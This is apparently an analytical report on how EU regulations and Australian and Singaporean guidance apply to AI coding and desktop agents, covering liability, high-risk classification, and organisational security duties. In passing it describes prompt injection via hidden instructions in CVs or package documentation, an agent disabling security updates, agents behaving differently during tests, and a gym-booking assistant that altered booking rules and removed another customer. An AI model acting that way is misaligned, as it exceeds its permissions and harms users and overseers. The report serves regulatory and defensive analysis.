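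The duty of care over third-party components applies to the date package in the payroll software but not to the agent that chose it, because a component is something intended for integration into a system. Recital 34 suggests checking whether a component has a CE mark, whether it gets regular security updates and whether public databases list vulnerabilities in it, or testing it further. These checks suit packages that agents choose. If an agent recommends a package whose name an attacker registered last week, for example, its update history should raise suspicion. The checks will not catch a malicious release of an established package, as in the LiteLLM case, unless the company tests that version.

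The same distinction explains why the software bill of materials leaves out the agent, since Article 3 defines the bill as a record of the components included in the product. The Act asks for less than CISA does, because the list only has to cover top-level dependencies and can omit packages that the date package brings with it. The list also misses copied code, which agents could make more common. If an agent copies part of a library into the payroll code instead of importing the library, the list won't include that component, and a customer who later searches it for the library's flaw will find nothing. The hospital may not see the list at all, because the manufacturer decides whether to give it to users.

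An agent is a component of a product when a company ships it as part of that product. If payroll software includes an assistant that can query salary records, the payroll company should include the assistant's packages in its list of software components and the assistant's risks in its risk assessment.

The agent that wrote the code can still appear in the technical documentation. Annex VII requires the manufacturer to describe its production and monitoring processes and provide evidence of how it validated them. A sensible entry would record which agents can change code, what they can reach, who reviews their changes and which tests run before release. The company should date these entries, because it must keep the documentation for at least ten years and agents change much faster than that.

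### Whether AI has already outdated the Act

*Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, July 2026) argues that AI has undermined the assumptions the Act depends on. It covers AI agents that find and exploit flaws in other companies' products, and sets aside the security of AI products themselves. But a CE-marked coding agent would face the same attackers as any other product.

The paper identifies four unstated assumptions in the Act: that finding vulnerabilities takes scarce human skill, that a manufacturer can know on the day of release which exploitable flaws its product has, that exploitation is rare enough to stand out, and that manufacturers can fix flaws faster than attackers can use them. Mayoral-Vilches thinks the Act can still work if the first is false, because it never required manufacturers to fix every flaw, and they can set priorities and document them. If the other three are false,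 a product could pass every check and become easy to attack a week later without being changed. The manufacturer need not repeat the assessment, because a new attack tool is not a modification of the product.

The best evidence concerns the speed of exploitation. Across 3,549 pairs of published vulnerabilities and exploits, the median time to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to 5.3 days in 2023 and zero in 2025. The data cover only flaws with published exploits, so they do not show what share of all flaws attackers use. The same paper cites an experiment in which an agent built on GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when given their descriptions and 7% without them. Current models are much stronger, so the 7% figure probably understates what attackers can do now.

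The Act imposes more continuing duties than this argument covers. Manufacturers must update the risk assessment during the support period and fix vulnerabilities without delay. They must also test regularly and, under the guidance, consider whether new threats call for new tests. A manufacturer that has reason to believe its product no longer complies must correct, withdraw or recall it at once (Article 13(21)). National authorities can act against a product that complies but presents a significant risk to people's safety, essential services or other public interests (Article 57). The Act defines risk partly by how likely an incident is, and that likelihood rises as attackers improve. Mayoral-Vilches concludes that the Act takes no account of attackers' changing abilities, but the paper's provision-by-provision assessment leaves out both articles.

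The criticism of the CE mark is stronger. The mark records an assessment made at release, so a buyer cannot tell from it how secure the product is today. The requirement to fix flaws "without delay" also sets no number of days. AWS took 22 days to fix the project-file flaw in the software behind Amazon Q Developer, which may be quick for a software company but slow compared with an attacker using an AI agent. Buyers should therefore ask how long the vendor's recent fixes took and whether it retests against new attacks.

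Mayoral-Vilches proposes to replace the single assessment with continuous testing and defence by AI agents under human supervision. In trials on two robots, an AI defender cut an AI attacker's success rate from 79% to 14% on a humanoid and from 75% to 8% on a lawn mower. Mayoral-Vilches works at Alias Robotics, which develops AI security agents of this kind. The results suggest that such a defender can help on those machines, but they are weak grounds for requiring one by law. A defending agent also gives attackers another target, as Mayoral-Vilches accepts, and on a programmer's laptop it would be one more program with privileged access.

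### Compensation when an agent destroys data

The new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853), not the Cyber Resilience Act, covers compensation for damage caused by defective products, and it expressly treats software as a product. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. According to recital 31 of the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers are liable for damage caused by a lack of safety in their products even if they were not at fault, and failing to provide security updates can trigger that liability.

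The Directive covers the destruction or corruption of data only for individuals, and only if they do not use the data for professional purposes (Article 6). If a nurse installs a desktop agent at home and a defect makes it delete her family photographs, she can claim the cost of recovering them, though she has probably suffered no material loss if a free backup exists. If the same agent wipes a payroll company's customer database, the company has no claim under the Directive. A freelance programmer cannot claim for lost client work either, because data she uses even partly for her profession does not qualify. Businesses must rely on national law and their contracts with the vendor, which may cap what the vendor owes.

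This part of the Directive does not cover data theft, because an attacker who uses an agent to copy keys or salary records has not destroyed them. Data protection law may help in such cases.

For the losses it covers, the Directive reaches further than rules that depend on an attack, because a claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone exploited a vulnerability. An agent that deletes files during an ordinary task could be defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. If an outsider's text misled the agent and a defect also contributed to the damage, the vendor cannot reduce its liability by blaming the outsider. The user's carelessness can reduce the claim, and vendors are likely to cite any approval prompt the user clicked through.

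Courts must presume that a product is defective if it breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the damage that occurred. The security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act probably count as such rules, but most of them do not apply until December 2027. For the Directive's first year, someone who loses data to an agent will usually have to prove the defect without this presumption. The Directive does not cover free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, so a user of a volunteer's agent may have nobody to claim against.

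## Checking whether the EU AI Act applies

The Cyber Resilience Act covers an agent because it is software that someone supplies commercially. Under the EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, the heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on the purpose the vendor intends for it. Permission to run commands, read keys or install packages does not make a system high-risk. A coding agent that could wipe a company's servers may therefore not be high-risk, even though a simple program that ranks job applicants is.

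The Act has no category for agents, but its definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model cover them, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* The Commission calls its views on agents preliminary. Under Article 3, an AI system works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The payroll company's coding agent clearly fits this definition because it edits files and starts builds. The Act calls both the agent's vendor and the underlying model's maker "providers", but gives them separate duties.

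### The two routes into the high-risk class

Under the first route, in Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess that product. These laws cover goods such as lifts, toys, medical devices and gas appliances. Annex I does not include the Cyber Resilience Act, so a CE mark under that act does not make an agent high-risk.

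The second route, in Article 6(2), covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe this list as exhaustive. The guidelines are not binding. Consultation on them ran until 23 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?*, so details may change.

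An agent that its vendor sells for writing, testing and publishing software meets neither test. Software development is not one of the eight areas, and a programming tool is not a product under the Annex I laws. This holds whether the agent has administrator rights or asks before each command, because the European Commission considers that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose. If the payroll company uses its coding agent to write a program that ranks job applicants, the program will be high-risk and the company will be its provider, but by the same reasoning the agent will not be high-risk.

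Desktop agents are harder to classify. Under the draft, if a vendor presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses become part of the system's intended purpose. An exclusion in the terms of service will not help if the advertising shows the agent sorting CVs. Vendors that advertise coding agents for general office work risk the same result.

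*Boiling the Frog*, a 2026 paper that introduces a safety test for agents, gives the example of an employee who uses a general-purpose agent to filter job applications, and argues that the duties of a high-risk provider then fall on the agent's vendor. That is plausible if the vendor left such uses open. But the paper goes too far in suggesting that the draft could make every general-purpose model high-risk. The passage it relies on concerns systems, not models, and treats linked agents as one system only when together they serve an intended high-risk purpose.

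If the vendor excluded high-risk uses, the provider's duties can still pass to a deployer under Article 25 if it changes an agent's purpose so that the agent becomes high-risk. The original vendor must normally help the new provider with documentation and technical access. However, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council's amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, releases the vendor from that duty if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A hospital that adapts such an agent to screen nurses' job applications could therefore owe all the provider's duties without any right to the vendor's files.

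### Cases that change the answer

| Use of the agent | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the overtime calculation | No | Software development is outside all eight areas |
| Ranking job applicants, as the vendor advertises | Yes, with narrow exceptions | Recruitment is in Annex III |
| Any office work, with no consistent exclusions | Probably, under the draft | The vendor's description includes high-risk uses |
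| Sorting fault reports for a cloud company | No | It has no direct safety function |
| Triggering a safe stop at a designated water company | Yes | It protects people and equipment directly |
| Watching a power company's network for intruders | No | Its purpose is solely cybersecurity |
| Controlling combustion in a gas boiler | Yes, if the boiler needs outside assessment | A failure could produce carbon monoxide |

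Article 6(3) sets out exceptions for recruitment and other Annex III uses. They cover narrow procedural tasks and preparatory work, for example, but never a system that profiles people. Splitting the work among several agents does not create an exception if their combined output influences the decision.

Critical infrastructure is the area most likely to involve an agent with privileged access. To qualify under the European Commission's draft, the system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and a member state must have designated the operator as critical. Cloud, data-centre and domain-name services can qualify. However, an agent that changes server settings in these services to improve performance is not a safety component, even though a mistake could take thousands of websites offline.

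The published examples leave some cases unclear. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* classifies a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in electricity-grid data to support decisions about shutdowns, but not if it detects them for a human operator to check. An operator could describe the same agent either way.

The July 2026 amendments may also have made part of the draft out of date. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems that serve only non-safety aspects of user assistance, automation or convenience, as most agents do, but Article 6(1b) brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. For example, if a water company gives a coding agent write access to the software that controls its pumps, the agent would not meet the draft's test for critical infrastructure because it has no protective function. It may meet the new test, however, because its failure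 could harm people. The company should settle this with its national authority before granting access, since it may be the party that gave the agent its new purpose.

The failure test is better established for regulated products. In the European Commission's home heating example, AI that makes a gas appliance burn more efficiently counts as a safety component if its failure could cause an explosion or carbon monoxide. AI that adjusts heating schedules does not, because its failure would at worst leave the house cold. An agent shipped inside a product needs the same analysis, but one that only helped write the product's software does not, as under the Cyber Resilience Act. Machinery now has its own law, and the Commission must add matching AI requirements to it that apply by 2 August 2028.

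### What a high-risk agent must do, and when

The main duties apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. Both dates are later than originally planned, largely because the technical standards were late. A system already on the market when the rules begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. Vendors update agents so often that few are likely to stay exempt for long.

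If a hospital uses a desktop agent to rank applicants for nursing jobs, Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. A useful record would show which applications and instructions the agent read, which tools it used and what it sent out. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the agent must be able to understand its limits, reject its output and stop it. An approval prompt alone does not meet this requirement if the recruiter can't tell what she is approving.

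Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including resistance to outsiders who exploit weaknesses to alter the system's behaviour. The job applicant in David C's example does this by hiding an instruction in a CV.

In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude that a vendor must limit an agent's privileges outside the model. In practice, that means in the harness or the operating system. They reasoned from Article 15 because most of the draft standards were confidential when they wrote. They also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently comply if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace.

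According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the only harmonised standard published so far for high-risk systems covers quality management. A vendor that wants to prove its logs or isolation are adequate therefore has to do so without a harmonised standard.

### Credit for meeting the Cyber Resilience Act

A vendor can use compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act to show that a high-risk system meets the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, which the European Parliament and Council have now repeated in Article 42(3) of the AI Act, sets three conditions. The product must meet the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements, the manufacturer's handling of vulnerabilities must meet them too, and the EU declaration of conformity must show the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

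The credit does not cover accuracy, robustness, logging or human oversight, and a declaration that does not address attacks on the model would be a weak basis for claiming it. The credit has no effect for an ordinary coding agent, because Article 15 does not apply to that agent. The duties for Annex III uses begin nine days before the Cyber Resilience Act's main requirements, so a vendor that wants the credit from that first day must meet those requirements early.

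### Duties on the model, and whether they reach the harness

The Act has separate rules for the models that agents depend on. All makers of general-purpose models have had duties since 2 August 2025, such as documenting the model, and enforcement began a year later. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which are those trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations or designated by the European Commission. The Commission says a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in a designation.

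Under Article 55, the maker of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must test it, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model itself. Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live* lists cyber offences and loss of human control among the risks that supervisors will examine. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how to meet these duties, but following it does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Only harmonised standards can do that, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

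The European Commission points to passages on autonomous capabilities and agentic use in the GPAI Code of Practice, so a model provider that follows the code has to consider what its model can do with tools. But these duties concern large-scale risks from the model. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code requires a company to assign four internal responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A company could assign all four without making anyone responsible for whether its coding agent asks before running a command.

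Nannini and colleagues treat the model and the agent as separate regulated objects, even when one company makes both. On that reading, which follows the structure of the Act, the harness belongs to the agent. A model provider may have to consider harnesses in its assessment, because tools affect what the model can do, but Article 55 does not set rules for the permissions in somebody else's product.

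The 2026 amendments extend supervision to the harness. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, now has sole authority over most AI systems whose vendor also makes the model or belongs to the model maker's corporate group. Claude Code and Codex fit that description. The Office can demand access to such a system, inspect the company's premises, order changes and impose fines. It can therefore examine how a harness enforces permissions, but this supervision adds no security requirements. For an agent outside the high-risk class, the rules it can enforce are mostly transparency duties and bans on harmful practices such as manipulation.

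If a vendor builds its agent on another company's model, national authorities supervise the agent and the AI Office supervises the model, so an injection attack that exploits a weakness in the model and a gap in the harness could lead to two investigations. National authorities also supervise the payroll company as a deployer. They supervise agents in critical infrastructure or regulated products even when one company makes both the model and the agent.

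### Do the existing rules fit agents?

The Commission considers the existing definitions sufficient, though it says the AI Office may develop further strategies and has sought outside help to evaluate agents' safety and security. Nannini and colleagues agree that the Act already covers agents in principle, but find serious gaps in guidance and standards. They advise vendors to first list everything an agent does, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects, because these determine which laws apply.

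*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the difficulty lies in the Act's design, which assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each party has a distinct role. Agents strain all three assumptions because they acquire new tools, act over long periods and combine the work of several companies. The paper also finds that the Act's oversight duties suit closely supervised systems better than systems meant to run unsupervised, and that authorities lack the staff and expertise to supervise agents.

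The paper opens with an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked. A later version with better models and a supervising agent did much better at Anthropic, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Good results in one setting may therefore not carry over to another, which is a problem for an assessment made before sale. The experiment is weak evidence about the Act itself, because running a vending machine is not a high-risk use and the losses were trivial.

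The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because one mainly addresses whether the law covers agents and the other whether it would control them well. Neither answer helps much with an ordinary coding agent, because the Act's strictest duties depend on what a system is used for, while the agent's danger comes from what it can access.

Coding agents could reasonably be left out of the high-risk class, because a class based on access would also cover editors, package managers and many administrative scripts, and the Cyber Resilience Act already requires vendors to assess the risks of that access. However, a compromised agent can spread harmful code to thousands of customers, including hospitals, even if nobody uses it for a purpose listed in Annex III. The Commission can add uses to the annex only within its eight areas, which do not include software development, so putting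 coding agents in the high-risk class would probably require amending the Act itself.

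## Checking the duties of organisations that install agents

The payroll company and the hospital have their own security duties when they install an agent, even if the agent has a CE mark. In the EU, these duties come mainly from the NIS2 Directive, which covers sectors such as health and energy, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers finance. Neither law has rules specific to agents. Australia and Singapore have published more detailed instructions, but few organisations outside government have to follow them. In the table, "conditional" means that an instrument binds an organisation only if a law, a direction or a contract requires the organisation to follow it.

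| Instrument | Status | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive (EU) | Binding, through national laws | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors |
| DORA (EU) | Binding | Banks, insurers and other financial firms |
| Protective Security Policy Framework (Australia) | Binding for departments and similar bodies, conditional for suppliers | Central government, and suppliers whose agreements require it |
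| Information Security Manual (Australia) | Conditional | Organisations that a law, direction or contract obliges |
| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (five countries) | Advisory | Nobody |
| Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (Singapore) | Advisory | Nobody |
| Addendum on securing agentic AI (Singapore) | Advisory | Nobody |
| Advisories on OpenClaw and personal agents (Singapore) | Advisory | Nobody |

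### What NIS2 requires of the hospital

NIS2 (Directive 2022/2555) applies to organisations in sectors such as health care, energy, transport, water and digital infrastructure, generally if they have at least 50 staff, or a turnover and balance sheet above €10 million. The directive almost certainly covers the hospital. It may not cover the payroll company, because selling installed software is not a listed sector, but the company could count as a cloud provider if it also hosts payroll for its customers.

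Article 21 requires "appropriate and proportionate" security measures in at least ten areas, and three of these clearly apply to a desktop agent in the hospital's finance office. Access control and asset management require the hospital to know the agent is there and decide which accounts and records it may use. The rules on acquiring, developing and maintaining systems require it to consider security before buying the agent and deal with flaws that appear later. Supply chain security covers the hospital's relationship with the vendor. Because the duty falls on the hospital as an organisation, it is responsible even for an agent that a clerk installed without asking. The hospital's management must approve and oversee the measures (Article 20). For a large private hospital, national law must set the maximum fine at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

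When the hospital assesses suppliers, it must consider the quality of their products and their security practices, including how they develop software (Article 21(3)). That gives it a good reason to ask the payroll company which coding agents it uses, what they can access and who reviews their changes. But the duty covers only direct suppliers. The vendor of the payroll company's agent is not one, so the hospital depends on the payroll company's answers about that vendor.

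Cloud providers, data-centre operators, managed service providers and a few other digital businesses must also follow the more specific Implementing Regulation 2024/2690. They must grant access on the principle of least privilege, keep a register of direct suppliers, set security requirements for development environments, and detect or prevent unauthorised software, which would include an agent that nobody approved. They must also link each user's identity to a single person. A coding agent that runs under a programmer's account formally satisfies this rule, but the logs attribute the agent's commands to the programmer, who may never have seen them. A separate account for the agent, with a named employee as its owner, would serve the purpose of the rule better.

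### What DORA adds for financial firms

DORA (Regulation 2022/2554) has applied since 17 January 2025, and its rules on technology risk take precedence over those of NIS2 for the firms it covers. Under Article 28, a bank that buys an agent remains fully responsible for its own compliance.

Article 9 requires a bank to limit access to what approved activities need. The bank must also record, test, assess and approve changes to its systems before putting them into use, so a coding agent cannot release its own changes without these checks. Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 adds that the bank must be able to identify who did what in its systems at all times. It also extends the rules on developing software, in proportion to the risk, to systems that staff outside the technology department develop or manage. These rules therefore apply when an accountant asks a desktop agent to write a small program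 for matching payments, though the accountant will probably not realise it.

DORA also regulates the vendor contract in more detail than NIS2 does. The bank must keep a register of its contracts for technology services, and each contract must cover matters such as where the vendor processes data and how it will help after an incident (Article 30). If the service supports a critical or important function, the bank also needs rights to inspect and audit the vendor, and a plan for ending the service. A subscription that a programmer buys online with a company card is unlikely to include these terms. A free open-source agent may come with no service contract, in which case the contract rules have little effect, but the rules on access and changes still apply.

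If the payroll company hosts payroll for a bank, these rules affect it as a technology supplier, and the bank may use its contract to ask about the company's agents. DORA also requires financial firms to consider long chains of subcontractors when they contract for critical functions (Article 29). The maker of the model behind an agent may be part of that chain, so a bank may have to look further down the chain than the hospital does.

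### When the agent's vendor is a regulated supplier

NIS2 can also apply directly to an agent's vendor. The definition of a cloud service requires on-demand, remote access to a scalable pool of shared computing resources. An agent that runs its tasks on the vendor's machines fits this definition fairly well, but it is less clear whether a laptop program that only sends text to a remote model does. A vendor outside the EU that offers a covered cloud service in the EU must appoint a representative there.

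A vendor could also be a managed service provider, a company that installs, runs or maintains customers' systems through assistance or active administration. A vendor that only licenses an agent does not meet this definition, because the customer's own staff direct the agent. An IT contractor that uses an agent to patch a hospital's computers does meet it, so both the hospital's and the contractor's security duties may cover that agent.

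DORA treats any company that supplies a financial firm with an ongoing digital service as a technology provider, but most of these companies are affected by it only through their customers' contracts. EU authorities directly supervise only providers they designate as critical. Their first list, from November 2025, named 19 companies. It included the European units of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, all of which offer coding agents, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. The supervision concerns the risk a provider poses to the financial sector and does not certify its agents, so designation does not amount to approval of a product.

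### Australia's manual counts AI as a developer

None of the EU duties states what an organisation should expect of an agent that writes code. Australia's Information Security Manual comes closer. It is a catalogue of numbered security controls that the country's cyber security agency revises every few months. The June 2026 edition extended its development controls to AI-assisted and AI-driven work. The Australian Signals Directorate's current *Guidelines for software development* (2026) put this into effect by stating that, where they refer to software developers, "they apply to humans and AI".

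Under the new control ISM-2121, organisations should not use software developers who lack the cyber security knowledge and skills their tasks require. iTnews' *ASD draws a hard line on developers lacking security skills* presented it mainly as a rule for vetting people. Read with the sentence on AI, it also applies to the payroll company's coding agent. Other controls apply to the agent's work as they would to a colleague's. They require that development take place only in development environments, that every change link to a recorded request or decision, and that colleagues review critical and security-related components. Organisations should also fix dependencies to approved versions, under a control the agency added in September. This would have protected companies whose software automatically accepted the malicious LiteLLM releases.

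Several controls make little sense for a model. Developers without enough skill should be trained, and the organisation should keep a register of developers' knowledge and skills. A company cannot train its vendor's model the way it would train a programmer, although it can change the agent's instructions and tools. It is also unclear how long a register entry would stay valid when the vendor replaces the model every few months.

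IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence*, by the consultant Ghaith Kayed, lists questions the manual leaves open: how to assess an agent's competence, whether human review can make up for a weak model, and what evidence would show that an organisation has adequately checked AI-generated software. Kayed reads ISM-2121 as requiring an organisation to judge the agent against the risk and complexity of each task, so a list of approved tools would not be enough. Kayed's reading is reasonable, but two organisations could apply it in good faith and reach opposite conclusions about the same agent.

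The word "knowledge" in ISM-2121 is a further difficulty. Current models have extensive knowledge of secure programming, and in the same manual the agency expects organisations to use suitable models to help find flaws. But an agent with that knowledge can still follow an instruction hidden in a package's documentation, so it may be unsafe to leave alone with a programmer's keys. ISM-2121 is therefore a weak test of the main danger, which the agency addresses better in other controls.

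Three months later, it did so directly. The Australian Signals Directorate's *September 2026 changes* (2026) introduced these controls for agents, among others:

- Each agent has its own identity, separate from staff accounts and from other agents (ISM-2133).
- A register records each agent's owner, purpose, credentials, tools, permissions and the data it can reach (ISM-2134 and ISM-2135).
- A tool that an agent calls gets only the permissions that both the user's access and the specific task allow (ISM-2157).
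- Text from outside remains untrusted even after filtering, and the system prevents it from changing permissions or approval requirements (ISM-2158).
- A person approves sensitive or high-impact actions before the agent carries them out (ISM-2113). Previously the agent only had to flag actions that the organisation had defined as risky.

A coding agent that runs under a programmer's account, as many do by default, fails ISM-2133 and probably ISM-2157. The buyer can fix the ISM-2133 failure by creating a separate account for the agent. Meeting ISM-2157 depends largely on the harness, and the agency placed it among the controls for developing AI applications, so the buyer will need the vendor's help or have to build its own restrictions around the product.

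### Whom the manual binds

According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Using the cyber security framework* (2026), anyone is legally required to follow the manual only if legislation or a lawful direction compels them. iTnews reports that all government agencies and organisations that process government data must follow it. Both can be true if the obligation iTnews describes comes from government policy and contracts.

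The policy is the Protective Security Policy Framework, and the Department of Home Affairs issued its 2026 release on 1 July. Australian Government Architecture's *Protective security policy framework* says the framework binds non-corporate Commonwealth entities (departments and other bodies that are legally part of the central government). It also applies to service providers whose agreements require it. The law firm Mallesons' *The Protective Security Policy Framework has been updated* (2025) adds that government-owned companies need only treat it as better practice. The payroll company should therefore look for the manual in its contract if it sells to an Australian department, but the framework doesn't make the manual mandatory if the company sells only to shops in Melbourne.

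Even an organisation that must follow the manual does not have to adopt every control. It chooses controls that suit the system's risks, checks that they work, and asks a senior official, usually the chief information security officer, to accept the remaining risk. The official can refuse, limit what the system may do, or set an expiry date for the permission. An expiry date is particularly useful for an agent because its model and tools may be different in six months.

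The policy's firmest technical requirements also leave out most of this. They draw on the Essential Eight, a short list of basic protections, and iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that government bodies must reach a set level on some of these protections. The new AI controls are not on that list, so an agency could reach the required level without considering its coding agents.

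### The joint guidance from five countries

Six agencies from five countries, including the Australian Signals Directorate, published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026. The guidance is advisory everywhere. It sorts the risks of agents into five classes, and most of its examples concern office work more than programming.

| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its job needs | An attacker compromises a minor tool and uses a purchasing agent's access to approve payments |
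| Design and configuration | Permissions rest on old decisions, or systems lack separation | A support agent checks permissions once at start-up, and an attacker exploits the outdated approval |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unwanted way | An agent told to keep a system running turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | Errors spread between connected agents and tools | One agent accepts another's invented answer as fact |
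| Accountability | Nobody can trace which part caused an action | Several agents approve a payment together, and their separate logs don't explain it |

The classes overlap in the agencies' own scenarios. If injected text led the payroll agent to copy a key, that would be a behaviour failure, but the damage would depend on the agent's privileges, and the log might attribute the copying to the programmer. The list is therefore more useful as a set of questions to ask before installing an agent than as a way to classify incidents afterwards.

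The agencies advise organisations never to grant agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to consider simpler options, such as removing a repetitive process. An organisation that goes ahead should start with a narrow set of permissions and widen it only as the results justify. People should decide which actions need approval, and the agent should not be able to make that decision. The organisation's policies should name who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns its risk, which NIS2 and DORA leave partly to each firm.

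### Whether agents should do only low-risk work

The agencies' strictest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Much of what programmers already do with agents is sensitive and not low-risk, such as work on payroll code, which handles people's wages.

The agencies' main argument is that nobody can yet test agents well enough to justify wider use. They write that current evaluation methods are sensitive to small differences in wording and capture real conditions only in part, so reliable validation is "nearly impossible". Models may also behave differently during tests. If an organisation cannot measure how often an agent will go wrong, it is sensible to limit what the agent works on instead. Prompt injection strengthens the case for limits because better instructions won't remove it.

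An incident in August partly supports them. An AI assistant, asked to reserve gym classes, altered the booking system to book further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded on 11 August by repeating its advice, this time for individuals. Booking a gym class is a very low-risk task, but the harm came from what the agent was able to change, so the incident is stronger evidence for limits on access than for a list of suitable tasks.

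The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also makes part of the case on the other side. Its update on harnesses urges organisations of all sizes to use AI to find and fix flaws in their own software, and warns that defenders must adopt these tools at least as quickly as attackers. Its examples include a security tool built on Codex, and a Microsoft system of more than 100 specialised agents that, according to Microsoft, helped find flaws in Windows networking and authentication, which is sensitive work. The agency consulted Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic on the update, and all three benefit if more organisations adopt such tools, but attackers' growing use of AI is still a good reason not to wait.

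The Information Security Manual is also in tension with the advice to limit agents to low-risk uses. Its control restricting an agent to the minimum tools and permissions applies at every classification level, up to TOP SECRET. This isn't a recommendation to use agents on such systems, but the agency evidently expects that some organisations will. The joint guidance itself describes how to approve an agent's high-stakes actions, which an organisation that strictly followed the advice would never need to do.

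The two positions fit together better if an organisation judges risk by access as well as subject. An agent that searches a copy of the payroll code for flaws on an isolated machine, with no keys and no route to customers, can do little damage even if an outsider's text misleads it, but the same agent on the programmer's laptop can do a great deal. The guidance offers some support for this, because it tells organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. By that measure, editing a draft that a colleague will review is low-risk, but publishing a release or deleting a database is not. The "non-sensitive" condition is harder to satisfy, because the source code may itself be confidential and the agencies give no definition that would settle the question.

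Few software companies will follow the advice exactly. The prohibition on broad access is much easier to defend, and it would have reduced the damage in several known attacks. A company that lets agents do more than the agencies recommend should at least record which tasks it allows, what safeguards apply and who accepted the risk, since a customer or regulator may later ask why it didn't follow the guidance.

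### Singapore's advice

Singapore's government has published more advice on agents than most, all of it voluntary. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates the media and promotes the technology sector, released the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* lists the framework's four steps: assess risks and limit agents' powers, make people accountable at critical points, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and train users.

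The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents* (2026) gives two examples of when a person should step in: when data is about to be permanently deleted, and when a delivery agent picks a route twice as long as usual. The longer route is a sign that something may have gone wrong, even though it is neither irreversible nor particularly dangerous. The same idea could apply to coding agents. If an agent changes 40 files in response to a request for a one-line fix, the change is worth reviewing even if no single edit is dangerous.

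The framework covers governance generally, while the addendum to Singapore's guidelines on securing AI systems covers security. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore published the addendum, *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), on 17 June after a public consultation. The addendum uses coding assistants as one of its worked examples and asks organisations to map the steps of an agent's work, look for points where an attacker could interfere, and choose controls to match.

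The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the measures as voluntary. It says that an organisation that rents an agent as an online service can't change how the agent works, but can use the measures to ask the vendor specific questions about existing protections. The payroll company could do this before it renews its subscription, wherever it is based. The addendum doesn't cover AI safety or the use of AI by criminals, so it deals more with attacks on an agent than with an agent's ordinary mistakes.

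On 14 May, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority told companies and private users not to give OpenClaw, a desktop agent, unrestricted access to sensitive files, other applications or live business systems, according to The Online Citizen's *Singapore warns against unrestricted use of OpenClaw AI agents on sensitive systems* (2026). The authority warned that poorly configured copies could act uncontrollably, stop transactions or expose personal data. In February, a compromised version of Cline had installed OpenClaw on users' machines.

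Two weeks later the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore issued its own advisory on autonomous agents. Digital Watch's *Singapore warns of cybersecurity risks from autonomous AI agents* lists its recommendations, including least privilege, trusted add-ons, human approval and prompt updates. On 6 November both bodies and the Government Technology Agency jointly issued another advisory on using personal AI agents safely. Employers have no legal duty to follow any of these advisories, but could use them to write rules on what staff install.

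### Limits on desktop agents in government offices

Governments can go further on their own computers. Singapore is building a registry of agents for 150,000 public officers, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers*. It will track who owns each agent and what the agent does. The registry is part of a set of tools that also includes a secure assistant for government employees. The register in Australia's manual serves a similar purpose, but each organisation keeps its own.

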